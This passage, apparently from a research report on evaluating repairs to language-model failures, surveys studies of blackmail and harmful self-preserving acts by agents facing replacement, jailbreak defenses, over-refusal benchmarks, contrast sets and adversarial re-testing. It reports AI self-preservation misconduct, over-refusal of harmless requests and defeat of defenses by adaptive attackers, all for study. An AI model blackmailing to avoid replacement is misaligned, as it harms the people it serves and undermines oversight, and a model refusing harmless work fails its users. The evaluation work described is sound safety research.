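The repair's success depended heavily on the quality of the answers in the advice data, not only on how much the dilemmas differed from the test. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting step, the misconduct rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no repair, even though the dilemmas differed just as much from the test.

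Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the honeypot tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

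Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in the test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. This difference may partly reflect exposure to the test scenarios or similar ones. Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios. Later models were not, but Anthropic published the original scenarios in 2025, so descriptions of them may appear in newer models' general training text. The controlled experiments avoid this problem because they used models whose general training took place before Anthropic published the scenarios.

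Small changes to a test can also show where earlier safety training stopped working. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, so part of its good behavior seems to have depended on the name. Renaming the assistant is an easy way to check whether a repair depends on this kind of surface cue.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the improvements survived further training. They trained several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and training strengthens those that score well. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end. But this training rewarded harmless behavior, so the result does not show that the improvements would survive long training on unrelated tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs would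 survive such training either.

### Does midtraining generalize?

Midtraining is a stage between pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast amount of general text, and the later stages that turn it into an assistant. Some researchers have used it to change how a model expects AI systems to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion weights. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

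OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. OpenAI compared three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents from Tice and colleagues' dataset in which an AI chooses good behavior over bad, and another on the same number in which the AI chooses bad behavior. The documents include invented news articles, research papers and film plots. The third version skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

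| Type of test | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios | Good examples did best, no documents came next, and bad examples did worst |
| Seven chat tests | Good and bad examples gave similar results on five tests, and both were at least as good as no documents on all seven |
| Tests of agents with tools | No significant difference on average |

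The differences were smaller even on multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook, which were only slightly less similar to the training documents. On one chat test, about concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples.

The version with bad examples works much like a sham repair, with the same amount of text on the same subject but the opposite lesson. The model trained on good examples did at least as well as the untreated one on every chat test, but bad examples had much the same effect. Without that comparison, OpenAI could have concluded that the good examples had taught the model to behave well. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. They may also have made the model better at recognizing tests, which OpenAI did not measure.

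A model spec is a written description of how a model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that follow it. The documents are meant to make clear what the model should learn from the conversations, because the conversations alone leave this open.

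In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model in the same way to prefer certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After the fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

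Li and colleagues' safety test used scenarios in which a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm. The table shows how often two Qwen models acted harmfully.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

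Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. However, the advantage of combining them depends on how much fine-tuning data is available. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct without the documents, so the test could no longer distinguish the two repairs.

These results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's documents showed AI systems making choices, while Li and colleagues' documents explained principles. OpenAI also left out any later training on good behavior, and Li and colleagues found that documents worked much less well without it. Li and colleagues tested only for misconduct by agents facing replacement, and they had written their spec to give guidance on self-preservation and on protecting one's goals, so their test was close to the training data in subject, though far from it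 in format. A blackmail scenario of this kind was the only chat test in OpenAI's study on which good examples clearly did better than bad ones.

Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, even though the only later training was on a small set of general conversations. All three studies found some benefit on blackmail or similar tests. They differ on how far the benefit extends beyond those tests. Kutasov and colleagues also found improvements on a broader automated assessment, while OpenAI found no consistent benefit from good examples over bad ones. To settle this, someone would have to train the same model on both kinds of document, with and without later training on good behavior, and run all the tests on every version.

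The evidence is mixed on whether explaining reasons is what makes a repair generalize, because adding detailed rules can also help. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third added detailed subrules of about the same total length as the reasons. Both additions reduced misconduct, but reasons were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules.

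### Rapid repairs for known jailbreaks

Earlier work on jailbreaks tested a narrower kind of generalization. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argued that developers may not be able to build a model that resists every jailbreak, but could watch for new ones and block each kind quickly. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, measures how well a defense works after its developers have seen only a few successful attacks.

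The benchmark covers six known attack strategies. In the main test, the defense received one successful example of each. A language model then generated up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, as repair data. Peng and colleagues tested the defense on new attacks that used the same strategies and on variants that, for example, disguised the text differently. None of the harmful requests in the test sets appeared among the original examples.

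The best of five defenses was a guard, a separate classifier that screens each prompt before the main model receives it. Fine-tuning the guard on the generated attacks reduced successful attacks by 99.6% for attacks that used the same strategies and 93.6% for those that used modified versions, averaged over three main models. When Peng and colleagues instead trained the guard only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks in the two test sets combined still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the generated attacks.

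Filters that match specific text patterns also reduced successful attacks using the same strategies more than fifteenfold after one example. But they lost much more of their effect on the modified versions than the guard did, as expected of a defense that depends on surface cues.

The fine-tuned guard rejected few harmless prompts, but this result is probably somewhat too favorable because Peng and colleagues took both the harmless training and test prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to that collection.

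More importantly, every modified attack was a version of a strategy the defense had already seen, so the 93.6% figure does not measure protection against a held-out family of attacks.

In a later jailbreak experiment by Chen and colleagues, large improvements on one benchmark brought no average improvement on others. This does not contradict the RapidResponseBench results, because their agents changed the model itself rather than adding a guard. A guard can also do well on held-out attack families, as AdvGuard did, at least when all the attacks share a goal.

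Peng and colleagues' approach relies on developers noticing each new attack strategy and responding quickly, so a repair does not have to stop entirely new strategies. They acknowledge that this is a poor defense when a single harmful answer could cause great damage, because developers can make the repair only after an attack has succeeded.

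## Contrast sets: cases that should change and cases that should not

Many of the jailbreak repairs that Chen and colleagues rejected had scored well because they made the model refuse more requests of every kind. A contrast set can catch this. It is a group of nearly identical inputs whose correct outputs differ because of one feature, so a model passes only if it changes its answer when that feature changes.

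### Small edits that change the right answer

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed contrast sets because test cases usually come from the same source as the training data and share its gaps. In SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the words "cat" and "sleeping" almost never appear when the first sentence implies the second, but often do when the two contradict each other. A model can score well by treating these words as signs of contradiction, and more test cases from SNLI would not reveal this reliance.

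To build a contrast set, an expert makes a small edit to a test case, usually changing the correct answer but leaving incidental features in place. For example, if "We ate spaghetti with forks" becomes "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", a program that analyzes grammar should link the last two words to "spaghetti" instead of "ate". The invariance tests in CheckList keep the correct answer the same, so they can't show whether a model changes its answer when it should.

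Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits, because they know what the dataset was meant to test. The paper also advises against looking at a model's outputs while editing, because the set would then reflect that model's quirks. Evaluators of a repair should therefore write the set before seeing the repaired model's answers. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take 17 to 50 hours.

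Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten existing datasets and tested one strong model of the time on each. Every model did worse on the edited cases than on the original test set, by 4.6 to 25.7 percentage points. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop, because when researchers who had not written the edits took the test on four of the datasets, their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points. The models are long out of date, but the scoring method is still useful.

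### Consistency

Consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every case right, including the original. Suppose each set is a pair, and the model's accuracy is a on the originals and b on the edited versions. Consistency can't be higher than the smaller of a and b, or lower than a + b − 1. If errors on the originals and the edited versions are independent, consistency is a × b.

The table applies this to invented models that receive pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

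| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Refuses at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Right on 90% of each side, independent errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

A test on harmful requests alone would rank the model that refuses everything first.

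Five of Gardner and colleagues' datasets have exactly one edited case for each original, so their results can be compared with the a × b formula. All figures are percentages, and the fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

| Dataset | Original test set | Edited cases | Expected consistency if errors were independent | Actual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (verdicts of film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 79 | 77.8 |
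| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 77 | 78.8 |
| ROPES (reasoning about a passage) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 16 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 5 | 8.0 |
| English grammar | 64.7 | 46.0 | 30 | 17.3 |

Four models come close to the expected figure. The grammar model, which had scored 95.7% on a standard grammar benchmark, falls far below it because it tends to link the phrase to the same word whatever the phrase contains, so a correct answer to one sentence often means a wrong answer to the other. A consistency well below a × b is a sign that a model relies on a shortcut.

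Consistency also falls as sets get larger. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, passes 81% of pairs and 59% of sets of five. Evaluators should use the same sets before and after a repair, and should not compare consistency between benchmarks with sets of different sizes.

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets, like other tests, can reveal a fault but can't confirm its absence, because nobody can write every possible edit.

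### A contrast set for the invented assistant

In the behavioral suite for the invented assistant, the repair raised the pass rate on experts' false claims from 60% to 96% but lowered it on their true claims from 98% to 59%. If those cases had been pairs, consistency would have been between 58% and 60% before the repair and between 55% and 59% after it, so the repair could have improved it by at most one point. Evaluators still need the score for each side, because consistency alone would not show that the assistant had gone from agreeing too much to disagreeing too much.

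A useful contrast set varies both the claim and the user who makes it. In this example, the claim is either that concrete hardens by drying out, which is false, or that it hardens by reacting with water, which is true. The user either claims to be a structural engineer or mentions no profession. The table shows which of the four cases an assistant would get right under each of five habits.

| Habit | Engineer, false claim | Engineer, true claim | No profession, false claim | No profession, true claim |
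|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every claim | right | right | right | right |
| Agrees with experts, checks other claims | wrong | right | right | right |
| Contradicts experts, checks other claims | right | wrong | right | right |
| Agrees with everyone | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Contradicts everyone | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Only the assistant that checks every claim passes the whole set, and each of the other habits produces its own pattern of errors.

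One set is not enough, because the assistant could also pass it by rejecting any message that contains "drying out". A second set about adobe, the mud brick, would reveal this, since adobe does harden by drying. As with held-out families, evaluators should first ask about each claim in neutral wording to check that the assistant knows the answer.

Because sampled answers vary between runs, evaluators can run each case several times, multiply the pass rates of the cases in a set, and average the products over all sets. If an assistant passes the four cases in a set 100%, 90%, 100% and 80% of the time, it has a 72% chance of getting all four right in a single run.

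### Over-refusal in current models

Safety training can teach a model to refuse requests that merely resemble harmful ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the examples "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" XSTest, a common benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones in similar language. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used it on Olmo-3-7B, a model with no assistant training. When the researchers started each reply with an apology, the model refused unsafe requests but also safe ones, such as a request to stop a Python process. If they had tested only the unsafe prompts, adding the apology would have looked like an effective repair.

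Even a benchmark with both kinds of prompt can hide over-refusal if evaluators combine the results into one number. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) calculates an overall error rate for XSTest:

error rate = 250/450 × share of safe prompts refused + 200/450 × share of unsafe prompts fully answered

On a test set with five safe prompts for every four unsafe ones, a model that refuses 18% of the safe prompts and answers none of the unsafe ones has an error rate of 10%. A model that refuses no safe prompts and answers 22.5% of the unsafe ones has the same error rate. The two models would need different repairs, so developers need the two rates reported separately.

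Results also depend heavily on how closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 new pairs, generated by a language model to extend the 100 pairs in JailbreakBench. The harmless prompts share key nouns with their harmful partners and have an ambiguous, educational or fictional framing. Models refuse about 18% to 20% of them, similar to the rate on the original pairs. But models almost never refuse harmless prompts that state a protective purpose, such as a request to explain how to prevent an attack, so a benchmark made up only of such prompts would have found almost no over-refusal.

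*Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates difficult harmless prompts more systematically, by combining dangerous-sounding words with contexts that make them innocent, such as "morphine" in academic chemistry or "liquidate assets" in venture capital. Testers can then easily see which words or contexts a repaired model still misjudges.

For models that can call tools, *Lumen-bench* (2026) has 11 pairs of requests, one for each ethical category. In the financial pair, the harmless request is to pay an authorized invoice and the harmful one involves asking for a bribe. The benchmark covers several models, languages and prompts, giving 3,300 pairs of results. The table gives separate totals for the harmless requests and the harmful requests.

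| Result | Pairs | Share of 3,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the harmless request | 2,733 | 82.8% |
| Took no harmful action | 2,987 | 90.5% |
| Both | 2,462 | 74.6% |

In 525 of the 2,987 apparently safe results, the model had not completed the harmless request either, so *Lumen-bench* does not count them as evidence of safe and capable behavior. Some of these models may have been unable to use the tool, which is different from refusing. The requests in a pair also differ by more than one small edit, so one may be harder to complete than the other. Because *Lumen-bench* tests finished models, it does not show how much over-refusal their safety training caused. To measure that, evaluators would have to run the same pairs on each model before and after the training.

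Testing only a single exchange can also overstate how well a model refuses harmful requests. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures how often a model that at first refuses a dangerous request later carries it out under continued pressure. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Evaluators who test harmful requests over long conversations should test the harmless versions over equally long ones, because a repair that makes refusals last longer could also make a mistaken refusal harder to reverse.

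### Paired tests in knowledge editing

Knowledge editing is a kind of repair that changes one fact in a language model, usually by altering a small part of its weights. Researchers test three things after an edit:

- **Generality:** paraphrases of the edited question should produce the new answer.
- **Specificity:** other facts should stay the same. Some papers call this locality.
- **Ripple effects:** facts that logically follow from the edit should change too.

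Standard tests covered the first two. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) added the third with a benchmark called RippleEdits. The table shows its six criteria applied to a made-up edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
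| Logical generalization | Who are Carminowe's siblings? | Yes, to include Prince |
| Composition with facts about the new object | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes, to include Carminowe's |
| Composition with facts about another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes, because Prince founded it |
| Other names for the subject | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes, because this is Prince's full name |
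| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on models with up to 20 billion weights. They counted only edits that had worked on the edited fact, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. A wrong answer therefore meant that the edit had not extended correctly or had changed other knowledge. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%. The models scored at least 86.8% in every setting on questions that used another name for the subject, but they did much worse on most other criteria.

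For the model GPT-2, the editing method ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and 37.6% on relation specificity. The second figure means that editing one fact about someone usually damaged other facts the model had known about the same person. Cohen and colleagues examined failures from ROME and from a method that puts the new fact in the prompt, and found that the model had kept its old answer in at most 32% of them. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer, produced unrelated text, or avoided answering, so most failures were not simply cases that the edit had failed to reach.

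Putting the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", gave the best results overall. For LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. But developers have to supply the fact each time a question depends on it.

Even the basic test of whether an edit worked can be misleading. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called QAEdit from three sets of ordinary factual questions. They used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers, one at a time. The standard evaluation for editing research gave an average success rate of about 96%. A more realistic evaluation gave 38.5% for Llama-2-7b-chat. The model had failed all these questions before editing, so the closed fraction was 0.385.

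Four features of the standard evaluation explain the difference. The question has exactly the same form as in the edit. The evaluation uses teacher forcing, which means that after each piece of the answer, the software gives the model the correct text so far, even if the model made a mistake. The software also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer and gives partial credit for each matching piece of text. Yang and colleagues tested these features on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. In the table of their results, each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

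| Evaluation | Fine-tuning (FT-M) | ROME | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Add ordinary task instructions to the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Let the model continue from its own output | 80.0% | 85.1% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

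The standard evaluation ranks GRACE second, although it fails every question under realistic conditions. Scoring the full output matters because edited models often give the right answer and then keep writing. One model, edited to answer "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The standard evaluation would have counted this as correct because it ignores everything after the date.

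Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model. In the realistic evaluation, fine-tuning corrected 40.5% of the questions on average, while the other methods averaged only about 3%. GRACE scored 100% for specificity on all three models because it changed almost nothing, and it corrected only about 2% of the questions. A specificity score is therefore misleading without a success rate, as is a refusal rate measured only on harmful requests.

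It also matters how close the unchanged facts are to the edit. In one of QAEdit's examples, the edit concerns whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the specificity question is about when workers built a clock tower in London. Single edits did well on this kind of test. RippleEdits tests other facts about the same person, and Cohen and colleagues found much more damage there. To detect over-correction, evaluators should include facts closely related to the edit, just as they should include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

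### Pairs as repair data

Developers can also train on pairs. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews to reverse their verdicts, without making unnecessary changes. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 to 8 out of 10. Almost every review then appeared with both verdicts, so features the workers left alone, such as the film's genre, no longer predicted the verdict.

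A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on original test reviews but only 55.7% on rewritten ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on the original test reviews and 92.0% on the rewritten ones. The rewritten test reviews were collected the same way as the rewritten training reviews, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the network would perform on text from elsewhere.

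Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested the wider kind of generalization. They used Kaushik and colleagues' other dataset, in which workers had edited sentence pairs from SNLI, and trained the model RoBERTa on three sets:

- 1,700 original pairs together with their edited versions, 8,300 in total
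- 8,300 ordinary pairs from SNLI
- the 1,700 original pairs alone

Training on the minimally edited data gave better results on sentence pairs from other sources than training on the original pairs alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. One reason may be that edited sentences repeat most of the original wording. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

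Minimal edits can also introduce or strengthen a surface cue. When Huang and colleagues added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to test sentences, the model trained on edited data did worse than the one trained on the originals alone. They suspect that the edits strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction. This is plausible because Kaushik and colleagues list adding or removing a negation among their workers' common edits. If workers often make a sentence false by inserting "not", the model can learn to predict contradiction from that word without comparing the two sentences.

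More varied edits may help with both problems. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews to reverse their verdicts, changing more of the text than minimal edits do. In some settings, models trained on these rewrites did better than models trained on people's minimal edits, including on reviews from other sources.

Pairs have worked better in recent research on over-refusal. *Safety for Whom?* describes training pairs that mention the same political event or institution. The model should answer a request for a factual explanation and refuse a request to argue for one side. Adding such pairs sharply reduced mistaken refusals on prompts outside the training distribution, while the refusal rate for requests to argue one side stayed high. Kim and Kim found that stock refusal phrases in the training data encourage a model to rely on superficial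 cues. Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced mistaken refusals and kept safety at a comparable level.

The agents' best repair for deception in Chen and colleagues' experiments also used pairs. Gemma-2-2B, the model they repaired, often answered a neutral question correctly but repeated a false statement if the prompt had already asserted it. For example, it named Canberra as the capital of Australia when the question was neutral, but named Sydney if the prompt had done so. One agent flagged a risk that simply training the model to ignore the added text would also make it ignore legitimate instructions, such as a request for a particular format.

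The agent instead built pairs of prompts from lists of capitals, currencies and other simple facts. The prompts in each pair were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The training answer to the false version corrected the statement, and the answer to the true version accepted it and continued. Other examples taught the model to keep its answer under pressure and to follow harmless formatting instructions. The training set had roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and the model itself generated nearly all the answers.

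The repair achieved a closed fraction of 0.82, but this is the combined score on the benchmarks that the agents optimized. It also does not show how much the pairs contributed, because the repair included other kinds of training. The best human proposal for the same failure included a similar precaution. For every four pressured prompts, it would have added about one example that pushed the model toward the truth or contained a true statement, so that the model did not learn to contradict users by reflex.

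As with behavioral suites, developers can't use the same pairs to train a model and to test it. Gardner and colleagues keep contrast sets out of training because a model could learn new shortcuts from them. Popular benchmarks can easily end up in both training and testing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which introduces a repair for over-refusal, lists the same 250 safe prompts from XSTest as training data and as one of its five tests of over-refusal. Its results on the other four tests are better evidence that the repair generalizes.

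Developers should keep both members of a pair together when they split pairs between training and testing. If the engineer's false claim about concrete is in the repair data and her true claim is in the test, the test case is almost a copy of a training example with the opposite answer. Holding out whole pairs prevents this but still tests only familiar kinds of edit. To test the invented assistant harder, the developers could train on pairs of chat messages and have someone else write pairs of uploaded documents, with half of the documents true.

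## Searching the repaired model for new failures

Test suites, held-out families and contrast sets all consist of inputs chosen before the test. They are good for comparing two versions of a model because both versions receive the same inputs. But the people who collected the known failures were looking for weak points in the old model, and a repair can move those weak points to inputs that a fixed set does not include. Evaluators therefore also need to search the repaired model for new failures.

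A model can pass every test in an existing set and still have failures that a new search would find. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced AdaTest, a tool in which a language model proposes tests and a person keeps the valid ones. They used it on Microsoft's sentiment service, which rated neutral sentences such as "I am a racial minority" as negative. When they ran the same tests on Google's service, it failed some in most topics but passed all those on immigration. After one more round of searching, this time against Google's service, they found that it rated "I am an immigrant myself" as negative. Amazon's service passed the enlarged set of immigration tests, but one new round of searching again found failures, such as "I am a DREAMer" (a term for some immigrants who came to the United States as children).

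These were three separate products, not one model before and after a repair. Old tests are even less likely to reveal failures in a repaired model, because its developers have usually trained it on data similar to those tests.

### The procedure

A re-search has four steps:

1. Run the original search on both the original and the repaired model, with equal effort.
2. Run a different kind of search on both models, again with equal effort.
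3. Let at least one searcher use full knowledge of the repair.
4. Rerun every failure on both models, remove duplicates and accidents, and sort the rest.

Evaluators should search the original model again as well as the repaired one, using the same number of queries or hours, the same tools and the same starting prompts for both. The first failure count can't serve as the "before" figure because it came from an earlier search, often with a different budget and less practiced searchers. Searchers should not know which model they are testing. They also get better with practice, so evaluators should assign the models in random order.

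Someone who knows how a model was repaired can search more effectively by testing cases just outside what the repair covered. In the invented example, this person would see that the repair data contain only chats with self-described experts who are wrong, and would try uploaded documents, code comments and experts who are right. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most of the 12 published defenses they examined failed against attackers who adapted to them, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defenses in their original evaluations.

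The last step sorts the repaired model's failures into three groups:

| Group | Original model on the same input | Example for the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Old family | Also fails | A self-described chemist makes a false claim in unusual wording |
| New family | Also fails | A false claim appears in a spreadsheet formula, which nobody had tried before |
| Newly caused | Passes | A structural engineer says something true, and the repaired assistant contradicts her |

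Failures from a family the developers already knew mean that the repair is incomplete. Failures from a new family would have existed without the repair, and they mean that the developers' understanding of the problem was incomplete. Failures that the repair caused count as damage, even if they resemble a known family.

As with a discovery set, evaluators should run each input several times on both models, so that accidental failures do not look newly caused.

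### An example with two searches

Suppose two searches each send the hypothetical assistant 2,000 queries before the repair and 2,000 after it. The original search uses chat messages, and the other uses uploaded files.

| Search | Failures before | Failures after | Yield before | Yield after | Closed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.9 |
| Different | 30 | 27 | 1.5% | 1.35% | 0.1 |

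The original search found 40 failures in the original model and 4 in the repaired one, which supports the claim that failures of the kind it can find have become much rarer. If both models were equally easy to break and the queries were independent, a difference this large in the repaired model's favor would occur only about once in 100 million trials. However, the repair data came from this kind of search, so the drop is weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

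The different search gives no good evidence of improvement, since a difference of three failures could easily be luck. It also doesn't prove that the repair had no effect, because the counts are roughly compatible both with a repair that removed nearly half of these failures and with one that increased them by half. Together, the two searches suggest that the repair is narrow, with a generalization gap of about 0.8.

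Neither search measures how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, because both searchers were trying to make it fail.

A repair can also replace old failures with new ones while the total barely changes. Suppose that reruns show that the original assistant fails on 20 of the 27 inputs that the repaired assistant fails on, and passes the other seven, which are documents containing true claims. The repair has then reduced the original failures from 30 to 20, a closed fraction of about 0.33, but added seven new ones. A team that saw only the totals, 30 before the repair and 27 after, would think the repair had almost no effect on how the assistant handles uploaded documents.

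### Yield and time to first failure

The table shows yield, the number of failures per query. Another measure is the time to first failure, in queries or minutes. If the model fails on each query independently with probability p, finding the first failure takes 1/p queries on average. For the original search, that is 50 queries before the repair and 500 after it.

The two measures contain the same information in this simple case, but a single time to first failure is much noisier, with a standard deviation about as large as its average. If evaluators ran the original search once on each model and stopped at the first failure, the repaired model would fail sooner about 9% of the time, even though it fails only a tenth as often. They would need to repeat the search many times from new starting points to get a reliable figure.

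Yield can also mislead, because many searches are adaptive and use each failure to look for more. Such a search can find dozens of similar failures from one weakness, so a high yield doesn't always mean the model has many weaknesses. Time to first failure does not have this problem. It is also more relevant when one failure could do serious harm, because it estimates how long an attacker would need. If a search ends after 2,000 queries without a failure, evaluators should record the time as "more than 2,000 queries", because leaving the run out would make a good repair look worse than it is.

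For human searchers, minutes are usually a better unit than queries, because people spend most of their effort thinking about what to try.

### Attack time before and after a repair

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured search effort in minutes. Their system continued short stories, and a classifier was supposed to block any continuation that injured a character. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through. They repaired the classifier in three rounds by training it on failures. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, and a language model paraphrased these for the second. Contractors wrote the third set with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Every version of the classifier trained on the same number of examples, so the later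 ones had no advantage from extra data.

Contractors then attacked all four versions with the tool, spending about the same total time on each. They worked on one randomly assigned version per day and did not know which it was. The time per failure doubled from the first version to the last. A smaller experiment tested whether this depended on the tool:

| How contractors searched | Original classifier | Repaired classifier | Closed fraction (failures per minute) |
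|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes per failure | 26 minutes per failure | 0.50 |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes per failure | 44 minutes per failure | 0.55 |

The same figures show why equal effort matters. If the contractors had used the tool on the original classifier and worked by hand on the repaired one, the time would have risen from 13 to 44 minutes, and the repair would have looked much better than it was. If they had worked by hand on the original and used the tool on the repaired one, the time would have risen only from 20 to 26 minutes.

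An ordinary test set could not have detected the improvement. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new story excerpts, 2,447 of which contained an injury, and each version of the classifier missed two or three of those 2,447.

The researchers also tested each version of the classifier on the failures that contractors had found in the others. Inputs that made the final version fail made the earlier ones fail nearly as often, so most of these failures were old weaknesses that the repair had missed rather than new ones it had caused.

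The main limitation is that neither search differed much from the repair data, which included failures that contractors had written by hand and with the tool. The searches may have taken longer partly because the classifier had learned to recognize the contractors' style. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, in which the text only implied an injury. When the researchers used the tool themselves, with their own tactics, they produced failures with direct injuries. If they had relied on the contractors alone, the remaining failures would have seemed milder than they were.

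### Alternating search and repair

Developers can use the results of searching a repaired model to improve the repair, then search again. AdaTest does this with two loops. In the testing loop, evaluators start with a few tests on one topic. The software prompts the language model GPT-3 with about seven of them, favoring tests that the target model failed or nearly failed, to generate 25 to 150 new ones. It runs these on the target model and shows evaluators the most likely failures. Evaluators keep the valid ones, which the software can use in later prompts. In the debugging loop, developers fine-tune the target model on the tests they have collected, then start the testing loop again.

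Ribeiro and Lundberg consider the second search critical because early repairs often overcompensate. In one case, they fine-tuned a sentiment model to stop it from rating neutral statements about immigration as negative. The model then often rated strongly worded ones, such as "I oppose the muslim ban", as neutral. The first immigration tests could not have revealed this problem, because a model could pass them all by answering "neutral". The next round of testing found it, and another round of fine-tuning corrected it.

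Developers can't reuse these tests after training on them. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept this because AdaTest makes new tests easy to create. But if developers train on the failures from their final search, they have a new model that nobody has searched for failures.

Finding few new failures also means more when the search method is good at finding them. Ten people with experience in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. They found many in topics where the Microsoft service they were testing had error rates of 4% or less in earlier CheckList tests. For example, the service rated "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. In a second study, 24 people without technical training found about ten times as many failures with AdaTest as with an interface in which they wrote every test themselves.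 They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of that difference.

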